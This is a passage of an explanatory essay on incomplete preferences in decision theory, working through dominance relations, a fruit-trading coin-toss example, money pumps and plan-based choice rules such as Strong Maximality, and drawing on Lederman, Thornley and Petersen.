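# Incomplete preferences and Pareto dominance under uncertainty

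## What are incomplete preferences, and what makes one policy worse than another?

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The classical theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s, rules this out by assuming that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Economists and philosophers have since found that much of the theory still holds without this assumption.

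An agent with incomplete preferences can refuse every trade it is offered, never miss a result it would have preferred, whatever happens by chance, and still follow a policy whose expected value is lower than that of another available policy by every standard the agent holds. Whether that is a defect matters for coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else be liable to pursue "dominated" strategies. "Dominated" has more than one meaning, and when an agent's preferences are incomplete, whether its policy counts as dominated can depend on which meaning is used.

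### An agent with no exchange rate

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) describes an agent that likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate for trading one for the other. He writes each bundle as a pair, (apples, oranges), counted from what the agent now holds, so (0,0) means keeping the present stock and (1,1) means gaining one of each. The agent prefers (1,1) to (0,0). It prefers neither (0,0) nor (4,-2), which means four more apples and two fewer oranges, to the other, but it isn't indifferent between them either.

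The agent has no preference between (0,0) and (4,-2), but it isn't indifferent between them either, as the small-improvement test shows. Adding a tenth of each fruit to the present stock gives (0.1,0.1), which the agent prefers to (0,0). If the agent were indifferent between (0,0) and (4,-2), anything better than one would be better than the other, so it would also prefer (0.1,0.1) to (4,-2). It doesn't, because moving from (0.1,0.1) to (4,-2) means gaining 3.9 apples and losing 2.1 oranges, and the agent has no more of a view about that swap than about the original one.

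The name for this relation is a preferential gap. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe somebody who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and the person has no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment. An extra dollar of salary on either side settles nothing. (The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability".)

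An agent with a gap between two bundles will still choose one when offered both, perhaps by flipping a coin. An onlooker who sees only that choice can't tell a gap from a tie. The difference appears over several choices, as the bundles become slightly better or worse.

A gap can close if one option improves enough. If the agent gets the two oranges back, (4,-2) becomes (4,0), which it prefers to (0,0). This agent is an extreme case, since no number of apples would make up for the loss of one orange. Lederman also describes milder agents. Suppose an agent is sure that an orange is worth at least half an apple and at most two apples, but has no view on where in that range the true rate lies. It prefers (4,-2) to (0,0), because the trade gains three apples' worth at half an apple per orange and breaks even at two apples per orange. But it has a gap between (4,-3) and (0,0), because that trade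 gains two and a half apples' worth at the lower rate and loses two apples' worth at the higher rate. The extreme agent is easier to compute with, and the definitions are the same for both.

### Lotteries, and the axiom that Aumann doubted

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An example is a fair coin flip that yields (6,2) on heads and (0,0) on tails. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities.

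Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms about preferences over lotteries. ("Weakly prefers" means "prefers or is indifferent".)

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers p to q and q to r, it weakly prefers p to r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
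- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a single utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

Three of the axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together, while completeness requires the agent to have a view about every pair of options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory without this axiom, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of them all. Real people violate the other axioms too, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal. He doubted that rationality requires people to rank highly hypothetical options that will never come up, or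 options too complex to judge honestly. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, has the opposite preference when the chances are 25 and 75, and declines to name the break-even point in between. An agent with complete and continuous preferences must have such a point.

Preferences can also have gaps without any indecision when the "agent" is several people. A coalition might count one option as better than another only if no member objects. When its members disagree about two options, the coalition then has no joint ranking of them, even though each member's own preferences are complete.

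### One agent, many utility functions

The coalition is a good picture of how economists now describe an agent with gaps. They give it a set of utility functions, U, in place of a single one. For any two lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where ≽ stands for weak preference and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under the lottery p. This is a multi-utility representation. If the functions in U all agree, the agent has a preference (or is indifferent, if they all come out level). If one function favours p and another favours q, the agent has a gap.

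Two functions are enough for the fruit agent: u₁(a,o) = a, which counts apples, and u₂(a,o) = o, which counts oranges. The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when p gives at least as many apples and at least as many oranges on average. The coin toss between (6,2) and (0,0) averages (3,1), so the agent prefers the toss to a sure (2,1) and has a gap between the toss and a sure (1,2).

Counting fruit like this assumes that a tenth apple is worth as much as the first and that the agent does not mind risk for its own sake. The ranking of sure bundles does not require either assumption. In one proof, Lederman includes in U every function that never decreases when the amount of either fruit increases. Sure bundles keep the same order, but the agent no longer prefers the coin toss to (2,1), because U now contains, for instance, a function that assigns 1 to any bundle with at least one of each fruit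 and 0 to any other bundle. That function gives the sure bundle a value of 1 and the toss an expected value of one half. Two agents can therefore have the same preferences over sure bundles but different preferences over lotteries.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that someone might doubt completeness, and said the result would probably be a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never worked it out. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) contains the theorem people now cite for when such a set U exists. It keeps Transitivity, Independence and a slightly strengthened Continuity, and replaces Completeness with the requirement that the agent weakly prefer every lottery to itself. If the space of prizes is compact, as any finite list of prizes is, then preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by a set U.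 Conversely, any preferences with such a representation satisfy the axioms. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) restate the result for finitely many outcomes, also credit earlier work by Shapley and Baucells (1998), and add that the preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent them.

The theorem does not directly cover Lederman's agent because, as he points out, unlimited quantities of fruit do not form a compact space. This matters little, since one can simply write down the two functions in that case. Everything here also assumes that the probabilities are known. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, separates that case from ones in which the agent has a set of probability distributions and a single utility function, or is imprecise about both.

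The multi-utility representation implies Independence. Suppose we mix p with a third lottery r, in proportions λ and 1−λ, and mix q with r in the same way. For each u, we now compare λE_p[u] + (1−λ)E_r[u] with λE_q[u] + (1−λ)E_r[u]. The r terms cancel for every u, so the mixtures compare in the same way as p and q. Anybody who wants to drop Independence, as Lederman considers doing to keep an axiom he calls Negative Dominance, therefore has to drop the representation as well.

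The agent could also get rid of its gaps by adopting a completion, that is, a complete ranking that keeps all its existing preferences and fills in the rest. For the fruit agent, one fixed exchange rate does it: value each bundle at a + k·o, where k is the worth of an orange in apples. With k = 1, the bundle (4,-2) is worth 2 and beats (0,0). With k = 3 it is worth −2 and loses. The two completions agree on (1,1), as does every completion with a positive k, because a bundle with more of both fruits comes out ahead at any positive rate. (With k = 0 the agent would become indifferent between (0,0) and (0,1), a pair that it already ranks, so that is no completion.)

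For the same reason, adding all these fixed-rate functions to U would change none of the agent's preferences, but replacing U with just one of them would change them greatly. In a September 2002 draft, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok note that a single function of this kind carries strictly less information than the original preferences, because you can't tell from it which pairs the agent left unranked.

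### Three ways for one policy to dominate another

A world, or state, is one complete way the chance events could turn out. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent chooses at every point where a choice could arise. A policy and a world together determine an outcome, so a policy alone yields a lottery over outcomes. There are at least three defensible ways to define when one policy is clearly better than another.

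Statewise dominance compares the policies world by world. One policy statewise dominates another if it gives a weakly preferred outcome in every world and a strictly preferred one in some world of positive probability. With a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Better policy | (2,1) | (0,3) |
| Worse policy | (1,1) | (0,3) |

The better policy gives an extra apple on heads and the same fruit on tails.

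Stochastic dominance ignores which outcome falls in which world and looks only at the chances. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. Francis and Gustafsson illustrate it with dollars, and apples do as well:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Better policy | (4,0) | (2,0) |
| Worse policy | (1,0) | (3,0) |

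The better policy does not statewise dominate the worse one, because the worse policy gives one more apple on tails. But the better policy has a one-half chance of giving at least four apples, while the worse policy has no chance of this. Both have a one-half chance of giving at least three. The better policy is certain to give at least two, while the worse policy has only a one-half chance of doing so.

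The phrase "level of outcome" needs care when some outcomes are unranked. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* uses an example to show how the usual definition of stochastic dominance fails. Inga wants to write in a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, and she has a preferential gap between getting only the coffee and getting only the atmosphere. The first café offers both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she loses most of the day. The second is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere.

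For each possible outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to result in something at least as good. It has a better chance of both coffee and atmosphere (2/3 against 1/3), and the two cafés have equal chances of something at least as good as coffee alone (2/3 each), atmosphere alone, or the lost day. The first café therefore dominates by the usual definition. But it carries a one-in-three risk of a lost day, while the second carries none.

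Russell repairs the definition by letting a level be a set of outcomes that also contains anything at least as good as one of its members. "Coffee, or atmosphere, or both" is such a set. The first café reaches it with probability 2/3 and the second with certainty, so the first no longer dominates. Lederman instead divides both lotteries into slices and pairs each slice of one with an equally probable slice of the other. One lottery is better if some such pairing gives it an outcome at least as good in every pair and strictly better in at least one.

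The third relation, ex ante Pareto dominance, compares averages before any chance event resolves. One policy dominates another in this sense if it has at least as high an expected value under every utility function in U and a higher one under some. (The name borrows from welfare economics, with each utility function in the place of a person.) The fruit agent's earlier coin toss supplies an example:

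| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Better policy | (6,2) | (0,0) |
| Worse policy | (2,1) | (2,1) |

The averages are (3,1) and (2,1), so the better policy has more expected apples and equal expected oranges. It does not dominate statewise, since it is worse if the coin lands tails, or stochastically, since it has only a one-half chance of reaching (2,1). For an agent with a multi-utility representation, ex ante Pareto dominance is just strict preference between the two lotteries.

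Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, which implies ex ante Pareto dominance as long as the functions in U are faithful to the agent's ranking of sure outcomes. The last two tables show that the converses do not hold in general. How much stochastic dominance and ex ante Pareto dominance differ depends on U. They coincide when U is the set of all functions that never decrease as fruit is added, but when U contains only the two fruit counts, ex ante Pareto dominance holds between many more pairs of policies.

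A writer can say that an agent pursues a dominated strategy without specifying which of the three senses is meant in at least two settings. In the first, the agent maximises the expectation of a single utility function. A policy that dominated the agent's own in any of the three senses would have higher expected utility, so the agent would have chosen it. In the second, chance plays no part. Each policy then leads to one certain outcome, and all three tests reduce to whether the agent prefers one outcome to the other.

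The ambiguity of "dominated" matters when an agent has gaps in its preferences and also faces chance. The sure (2,1) in the last table passes the statewise test and fails the ex ante one, but this is not very surprising, because an agent that picked it would miss an outcome it prefers, (6,2), if the coin landed heads. Francis and Gustafsson define a stronger statewise condition, calling one gamble statewise maximal with respect to another if there is no world in which the agent prefers the other's outcome. The sure (2,1) fails this condition, but an agent that refuses some coin-toss trades between apples and oranges meets it. In no world would accepting have brought a result that the agent prefers, yet accepting ex ante Pareto-dominates refusing. The claim that this agent pursues a dominated strategy is therefore true in the ex ante sense and false in the statewise sense.

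## How can refusing every trade cost value when no world would have turned out better?

A single coin toss can produce the loss. Suppose a trader tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the trader offers the fruit agent four apples for two oranges, the trade (4,-2). If it lands tails, the trader offers four oranges for two apples, (-2,4). The agent sees how the coin landed and accepts or refuses the trade, and then the game ends.

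The two trades come from Lederman, whose consumer has a gap between each of them and (0,0). His introduction swaps the two fruits once, but here apples always come first. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* tells the same story about Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she has a gap between her present holdings and a trade of two marbles for four matchsticks. Mira decides before the toss whether to enter a gamble that Lederman calls the Hard Game, while the fruit agent decides after the toss, when it knows which trade is on offer. If the fruit agent is sure to accept either trade, it faces the same chances of the same bundles as somebody who enters the Hard Game.

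Lederman stipulates that Mira values each good linearly, at least over small amounts, and does not mind risk for its own sake. We already assume the same of the fruit agent when we count its apples and oranges, so we can evaluate a policy by its expected bundle alone.

Such an agent might refuse because it follows a simple rule of accepting a trade only if it strictly prefers the result to what it has. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) studies agents that trade this way. In its toy example, two people share a pizza and change the topping only when both prefer the new one, so either can veto a swap. The rule is cautious, and it resembles how people behave. Lederman notes that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have. An agent that follows the rule turns down (4,-2) on heads and (-2,4) on tails.

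### The four policies

The agent can say yes or no on heads, and yes or no on tails, which makes four policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Accept both | (4,-2) | (-2,4) | (1,1) |
| Accept only on heads | (4,-2) | (0,0) | (2,-1) |
| Accept only on tails | (0,0) | (-2,4) | (-1,2) |

If the agent accepts both trades, its expected gain in apples is ½·4 + ½·(−2) = 1, and its expected gain in oranges is ½·(−2) + ½·4 = 1. If it refuses both, its expected gain in each is zero. Accepting both therefore has higher expected value under both the function that counts apples and the one that counts oranges, so it ex ante Pareto-dominates refusing both.

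No fixed, positive exchange rate between apples and oranges would make refusing both trades the best policy either. As Lederman points out, every value function of the form ax + by + c, with a and b positive, ranks the gamble above present holdings. The gamble's expected value is a + b + c, while the value of present holdings is c.

In each of the other pairs, neither policy dominates the other. Accepting only on heads brings more apples but fewer oranges than accepting both: (2,-1) compared with (1,1). Accepting only on tails brings more oranges but fewer apples. Each of these one-sided policies also has a gap with refusing both, since it loses one kind of fruit on average. Refusing both is therefore the only one of the four policies that another dominates.

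If the coin lands heads, the agent that refused both trades has (0,0) and could have had (4,-2). If the coin lands tails, it could have had (-2,4). In each world, the agent has no preference between (0,0) and the alternative, so refusing both trades meets Francis and Gustafsson's condition of statewise maximality.

Accepting both also meets the condition, since an agent that ends up with (4,-2) doesn't prefer the (0,0) it gave up. Whichever way the coin landed, someone reviewing the results would have no grounds for complaint about either policy. Accepting both has an advantage only in the averages. It has none when we compare the chances of reaching each level of outcome, because refusing is certain to give the agent something at least as good as its present stock and accepting has no chance of doing so.

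### Where the gain comes from

It helps to set out the "accept both" policy by fruit.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Oranges | −2 | +4 | +1 |

Each column is one world. To judge the heads column, the agent would have to compare four apples with two oranges, and it has no exchange rate between them. It has the same problem in the tails column, where it would have to compare four oranges with two apples.

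Each row holds only one kind of fruit. The apple row is a bet that wins four apples on heads and loses two on tails. For somebody who values apples linearly and doesn't mind risk, this is a good bet whatever they think about oranges. The orange row is an equally good bet that wins on tails. Accepting both trades amounts to making both bets on the same toss.

The loss in each fruit is made up, but in the other world. Averaging the two apples lost on tails with the four gained on heads gives a net gain, though the agent will live through only one of the two worlds. When the agent ranks sure bundles, it compares only those available in the same world, so it can weigh the lost apples only against oranges.

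The committee picture makes this vivid. Put an apple-lover and an orange-lover in charge of the stock and give each a veto. On heads the orange-lover blocks the trade, which saves two oranges and costs the other member four apples. On tails the apple-lover blocks it, which saves two apples and costs the other member four oranges. Before the toss, each would gladly give up the veto if the other did the same, since each then expects to come out one piece of fruit ahead. After the toss, one of them always wants the veto back. (Wentworth and Lorell build their case that agents tend to fill in their gaps on bargains of this kind.)

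Lederman is suspicious of netting gains against losses across worlds like this. He compares the Hard Game with the Easy Game, in which the player gains four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails. The average is (1,1) in both games, because averaging discards information about which gains came with which losses. But the Easy Game has a prize, (4,4), that the player prefers to their current holdings, and the Hard Game has no such prize. He finds it plausible that someone could prefer the Easy Game to keeping their current holdings without preferring the Hard Game.

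The two games also differ if the trader offers the bundles separately after the toss. In the Easy Game, the agent would take (4,4) on heads and turn down (-2,-2) on tails, for an expected (2,2). The cautious rule works perfectly there because the agent has a preference in each world. In the Hard Game, the agent has no preference in either world, so under the same rule it keeps what it started with.

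Someone who evaluates policies by the two fruit counts can't treat the Hard and Easy Games differently when each is offered as a package, because the calculation uses only averages. Lederman doubts that rationality requires the agent to prefer the Hard Game to staying put, but the expected values are the same whether or not it does.

### How much rests on counting fruit

The apple bet is a good one only if an even chance of four more apples makes up for an even chance of two fewer. Linear value guarantees this, but other assumptions may not. Suppose the agent's two utility functions are instead the logarithms of how many apples and how many oranges it holds, so that each extra piece is worth less than the last. With s pieces of each fruit at the start, accepting both trades beats refusing both, under each function, when

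½·ln(s + 4) + ½·ln(s − 2) > ln s.

This simplifies to (s + 4)(s − 2) > s², which holds exactly when s is greater than 4. Mira owns five of each, so accepting is slightly better (27 against 25). With four of each, the policies tie. With three, refusing is better under both functions. Diminishing returns therefore give an agent that is short of fruit a reason to refuse, even if its preferences are complete.

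A larger set of utility functions can also remove the loss. If the set contains every function that never decreases as fruit is added, one of them assigns 1 to any bundle with at least the present amount of both fruits and 0 to everything else. Refusing both trades scores 1 on that function and accepting both scores 0, so an agent with this set has a preferential gap between the two policies. Whether the refuser does worse "by every standard it holds" therefore depends on which standards it holds, and the fruit agent's standards are the counts of the two fruits.

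The size of the loss depends on how wide the gap is. The agent with the narrower gap, which is sure that an orange is worth between half an apple and two apples, would accept both trades. But it would refuse less generous offers, such as (4,-3) on heads and (-3,4) on tails, and so forgo an expected gain of half an apple and half an orange.

More generally, suppose the agent is sure that an orange is worth between 1/r and r apples. The trader offers g pieces of one fruit for l of the other, and a coin decides which is which. If g/l is strictly between 1 and r, the agent has a preference gap whichever way the coin lands. By refusing, it gives up an average of (g − l)/2 of each fruit, which is less than l(r − 1)/2. If the trader asks for two pieces, the loss is less than one piece of each fruit when r is 2, and less than a tenth of a piece when r is 1.1.

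A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post makes the same point without algebra. The commenter writes that any agent that represents its preferences with finite precision will have tiny gaps in them, but the money it forgoes is usually small compared with the cost of working out more precise preferences.

The original fruit agent has no such limit on its losses, because no number of apples makes up for the loss of one orange. The trader could offer it a thousand apples for one orange on heads and a thousand oranges for one apple on tails. Following the cautious rule, the agent would turn both down, forgoing an expected gain of 499.5 apples and 499.5 oranges. Hardly anyone has preferences this extreme, so although the example keeps the arithmetic short, it is a poor guide to how much value is typically lost to a gap.

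### Accepting at random

In a comment on the same post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers two ways an agent with a gap might behave. It might always keep what it has, or it might pick at random, choosing one option with some probability p and the other with probability 1−p.

Suppose the fruit agent accepts whichever trade comes up with probability p. Its expected gain in apples is

½·p·4 + ½·p·(−2) = p,

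and the same sum gives p for oranges. Its expected bundle is (p,p), so compared with always accepting it loses 1−p of each fruit. An agent that flips a coin of its own over every offer expects half an apple and half an orange. One that accepts nine times in ten falls short by a tenth of each.

The agent might also treat the two offers differently. If it accepts with probability p on heads and q on tails, it expects 2p − q apples and 2q − p oranges. Raising both probabilities by the same amount t adds t to each total, so whenever p and q are both below 1, another policy gives more of both fruits in expectation. The agent can keep raising them until the larger one reaches 1, at which point it expects 1 − max(p, q) more of each fruit than it did under the original policy.

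If the agent is certain to accept at least one of the trades when offered it, no other policy dominates its own. Suppose it always accepts on heads and flips a coin on tails. It expects (1.5, 0), and any policy with more expected oranges has fewer expected apples. The agent loses expected fruit when it has some chance of refusing on heads and some chance of refusing on tails, not whenever it refuses or randomises.

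In this game, an agent with partially ordered preferences gives up nothing if it settles on accepting both trades, and it can do so without deciding what four apples are worth in oranges. The commenter who thinks tiny gaps do little harm therefore overstates the problem in saying that such agents will "inherently leave money on the table". The agent loses value only if it treats each gap as a reason to refuse the trade or toss a coin, without regard to what it would have done had the other offer come.

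### Playing more than once

Suppose the trader returns the next day with the same coin and the same pair of offers. An agent that accepts every trade ends up with (8,-4) after two heads and (-4,8) after two tails, each with probability 1/4. With probability 1/2 it gets one head and one tail and ends up with (2,2), the same result it would get for certain if the trader promised both trades in a row.

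In half of the worlds, accepting the trades would have brought the agent two more of each fruit. The agent prefers (2,2) to (0,0), so if it refuses every trade, it can no longer claim that no world would have turned out better.

That share grows with more rounds. If the coin lands heads h times in n rounds, an agent that always accepts ends up with 6h − 2n extra apples and 4n − 6h extra oranges. These always add up to 2n, so each round adds two pieces of fruit overall, and the coin only affects the split between apples and oranges. The agent ends up with more of both fruits when heads come up in more than a third but less than two thirds of the rounds.

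| Rounds | Heads needed to be ahead in both fruits | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 to 6 | 66% |
| 20 | 7 to 13 | 88% |
| 50 | 17 to 33 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 34 to 66 | 99.9% |

These figures come from binomial arithmetic, not from Lederman, whose game has a single toss. They assume that the tosses are independent and that the agent can go into debt along the way, since with three heads in a row it would lose six oranges, more than the five it might start with. The expected bundle after n rounds, (n,n), is meaningful to the agent only if value is linear in each good over the whole range. The probabilities don't require linearity, because more of both fruits is better for the agent however quickly its interest in them declines.

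After a hundred rounds, an agent that accepts every trade has gained an average of a hundred apples and a hundred oranges. An agent that tosses its own coin to decide whether to accept each offer gains an average of fifty of each. An agent that refuses every trade still has what it started with, and in about 999 worlds out of 1,000 it would have had more of both fruits if it had accepted every trade.

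Always accepting doesn't statewise dominate always refusing, even over a hundred tosses. If seventy land heads, the agent that accepts ends up with (220,-20), and it has a preferential gap between that and (0,0). But repetition removes the refuser's defence that no world would have turned out better. That claim is true of each round taken separately but almost certainly false of the hundred together. Someone who will only ever face one such toss can fairly reply that there are no later rounds to even things out.

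Large stakes alone do not remove the defence either. Suppose the trader tosses the coin once and uses the result for all hundred offers. Always accepting now brings (400,-200) on heads and (-200,400) on tails. The expected bundle is (100,100), as it was with independent tosses, so the agent that refuses everything still forgoes a hundred of each fruit on average. But there are only two worlds again, and the agent would not have preferred the bundle from accepting in either of them.

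## Why can a plan repair losses from a sequence of offers?

Suppose the trader no longer uses the coin and promises the fruit agent both trades, one after the other: four apples for two oranges, then four oranges for two apples. The agent can accept or refuse each trade, so it again has four plans.

| Plan | Final bundle |
|---|---|
| Refuse both | (0,0) |
| Accept both | (2,2) |
| Accept only the first | (4,-2) |
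| Accept only the second | (-2,4) |

Each final bundle is exactly twice the matching expected bundle in the coin-toss game, and refusing both trades is again the only dominated plan. In the coin-toss game, though, the agent never receives the expected bundle itself. Here, if it accepts both trades, it ends up with two more apples and two more oranges, which it prefers to (0,0). Since chance plays no part, refusing both trades is worse by all three tests of dominance.

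An agent that accepts only strict improvements refuses both trades, since neither is a strict improvement on its own. Even if someone persuaded it to make the first trade, it would refuse the second, because moving from (4,-2) to (2,2) would leave it with two fewer apples.

Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes such problems as series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. The fruit agent goes wrong by judging one trade at a time. If it compared the result of both trades with what it has now, the same cautious rule would lead it to accept both.

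### Two money pumps

A money pump is a sequence of offers that can leave an agent with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such sequences to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. Two standard pumps target agents with gaps, and four bundles are enough to set them out:

- A = (0,0), the agent's present stock
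- B = (4,-2)
- A+ = (1,1)
- A- = (-1,-1)

The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A-. It has a preferential gap between B and each of the other three.

The single-sweetening pump starts with the agent holding A. The trader offers B for it. If the agent refuses, the game ends. If it accepts, the trader offers A+ in exchange for B, so the agent would trade three apples for three oranges. The agent can therefore get A+ only by first accepting B. If it refuses B, it keeps A when it could have had A+.

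In the single-souring pump, the trader again starts by offering B for A, but then offers A- for B. In the second trade, the agent gives up five apples and gets one orange. The agent has no preference between B and A-, so its preferences allow it to accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with one apple and one orange fewer than it started with.

(The milder agent from earlier, which is sure that an orange is worth at most two apples, would never pay five for one. But it isn't safe from souring. It has a gap between (0,0) and (4,-3), and another between (4,-3) and (-0.1,-0.1), so a trader could cost it a tenth of each fruit.)

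In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth defended the rule of accepting only strict improvements. The rule protects the agent from souring, because the agent refuses B and keeps A. If the agent's preferences are transitive, no sequence of trades can leave it worse off than it began, because it strictly prefers each thing it accepts to what it held before. But the same caution makes it miss A+ in the sweetening pump.

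The opposite habit, accepting every trade that isn't for the worse, fails in the opposite case:

| Rule at each offer | Sweetening pump | Souring pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only strict improvements | Keeps A, misses A+ | Keeps A |
| Accept unless the trade is for the worse | Reaches A+ | Ends with A- |
| Choose at random across a gap | May keep A | May end with A- |

Each of these rules treats every gap the same way, and none prevents a loss in both pumps. An agent that valued an orange at exactly one apple would avoid losses in both even if it judged each offer separately, but it would have no gaps.

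Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An agent is unexploitable if its own preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. In both pumps above, the fruit agent could accept or refuse every offer without acting against a preference, so it is already unexploitable. It is not yet opportunistic, because it needs some way of choosing among the options its preferences permit.

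### Remembering earlier options

Thornley's repair is a single rule that forbids an agent from choosing any option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In online debates this is called the Caprice Rule. Within that limit, the agent may still choose arbitrarily between options it can't rank.

In the souring pump, the agent may keep A, in which case nothing further happens. If it instead swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so the rule forbids it to accept A- when the trader offers it, and it finishes with B. The agent never prefers A to B, so neither outcome is a loss by its own preferences.

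Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that Y is worse than X, so the rule requires Z, but the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is worse than X too, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X, so the situation never arises.

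Read literally, though, the rule doesn't prevent the sweetening pump. An agent that keeps A at the first offer hasn't previously turned anything down, because it turns down A+ only by keeping A. To avoid this loss, the agent has to consider everything it could end up with before it starts, and rule out plans that lead to something worse than another plan would.

Cyclic preferences pose a harder problem. In Gustafsson's example, somebody prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They start with A, trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with what they began with, less the money, even though they strictly preferred to make each trade. To avoid this loss, they have to refuse one of the trades, which goes against a strict preference between what they hold and what they are offered.

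Foresight helps this person a little. If they know they will pay to get from B back to A, then trading C for B amounts to trading C for A minus the payment, and they can sensibly stop at C. But they still prefer B to C. Whatever they plan to end up with, they strictly prefer some other result that the sequence makes available, so no plan satisfies them. The fruit agent always has at least one plan whose result it doesn't rank below any other, and in both pumps it has two such plans.

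### Choosing among whole plans

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires preferences to be Suzumura consistent, but not complete or even transitive. Suzumura consistency means that a chain of weak preferences that leads back to its starting point must not contain a strict preference. This excludes Gustafsson's cycle but allows incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this condition.

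Bradley proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first removes every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then removes any option it regards as exactly as good as one already removed, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. It may choose any option that remains.

The extra step matters only when preferences aren't transitive, so it makes no difference for the fruit agent. Suppose instead that an agent is indifferent between its present basket and a second basket with the same contents. It prefers (1,1) to the first basket but has never compared (1,1) with the second. The usual rule, Maximality, excludes an option only if the agent strictly prefers another to it, so it would allow the second basket. Strong Maximality excludes both baskets because the agent is indifferent between them. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least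 one option if the agent is Suzumura consistent, but can exclude every option if it isn't.

Strong Maximality by itself doesn't stop the souring pump if the agent applies it afresh at each offer. When it holds B and the trader offers A-, neither option is worse than the other, so both survive. Petersen adds a memory. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares plans for everything that is still to come, and a plan has to meet two conditions:

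- It is strongly maximal among the plans that are still available.
- If several plans pass that test, it isn't one that an earlier comparison had already ruled out.

The memory only breaks ties (or decides between options that the agent can't rank), so it never overrides a present preference.

In the sweetening pump, the agent starts with three plans: keep A, swap A for B and stop, or swap A for B and then B for A+. It prefers A+ to A, so it rules out the first plan. Both remaining plans begin by swapping A for B, so it accepts B. When the trader offers A+, the agent can take it or stay with B, since neither plan was worse than an alternative. It therefore avoids ending with A, though it may end with either B or A+.

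In the souring pump, the possible plans lead to A, B or A-. The agent rules out A- at the start because it prefers A to A-. It may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, both B and A- meet the first condition at the next offer, but only B meets the second condition.

If the trader promises to offer (4,-2) and then (-2,4), the agent rules out only the plan of refusing both, because that leaves it with (0,0), which is worse than the (2,2) it would get by accepting both. It can refuse the first trade, but it must then accept the second, even though it has no preference between that trade and keeping what it has. An agent that follows its plan can therefore treat the same offer differently depending on what it did before.

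Some people will find it odd that an earlier trade should matter when the agent has the same bundles in front of it whether or not it refused that trade. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) acknowledges that any cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves gives up separability, the principle that only what lies ahead should count. This drawback seems small for the fruit agent, because its preferences leave the later choice open and it has to settle that choice somehow.

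### What Petersen proves

Petersen proves that, in choices without chance events, an agent that is Suzumura consistent and uses Strong Maximality can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it never looks beyond the current offer. The result doesn't need the memory condition. A forced loss would require a chain of preferences that leads the agent back to something worse than what it started with, and Suzumura consistency rules that out.

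Avoiding missed gains takes more, and what an agent does also depends on how it plans. Petersen treats three well-known ways of planning:

- A naive agent picks an acceptable plan for the whole of the remaining sequence, takes the next step, and then looks again. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan that it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it goes along, and any plan that it accepts later is one it would have accepted at the start. It can reach every result that is strongly maximal from the outset, and no others.
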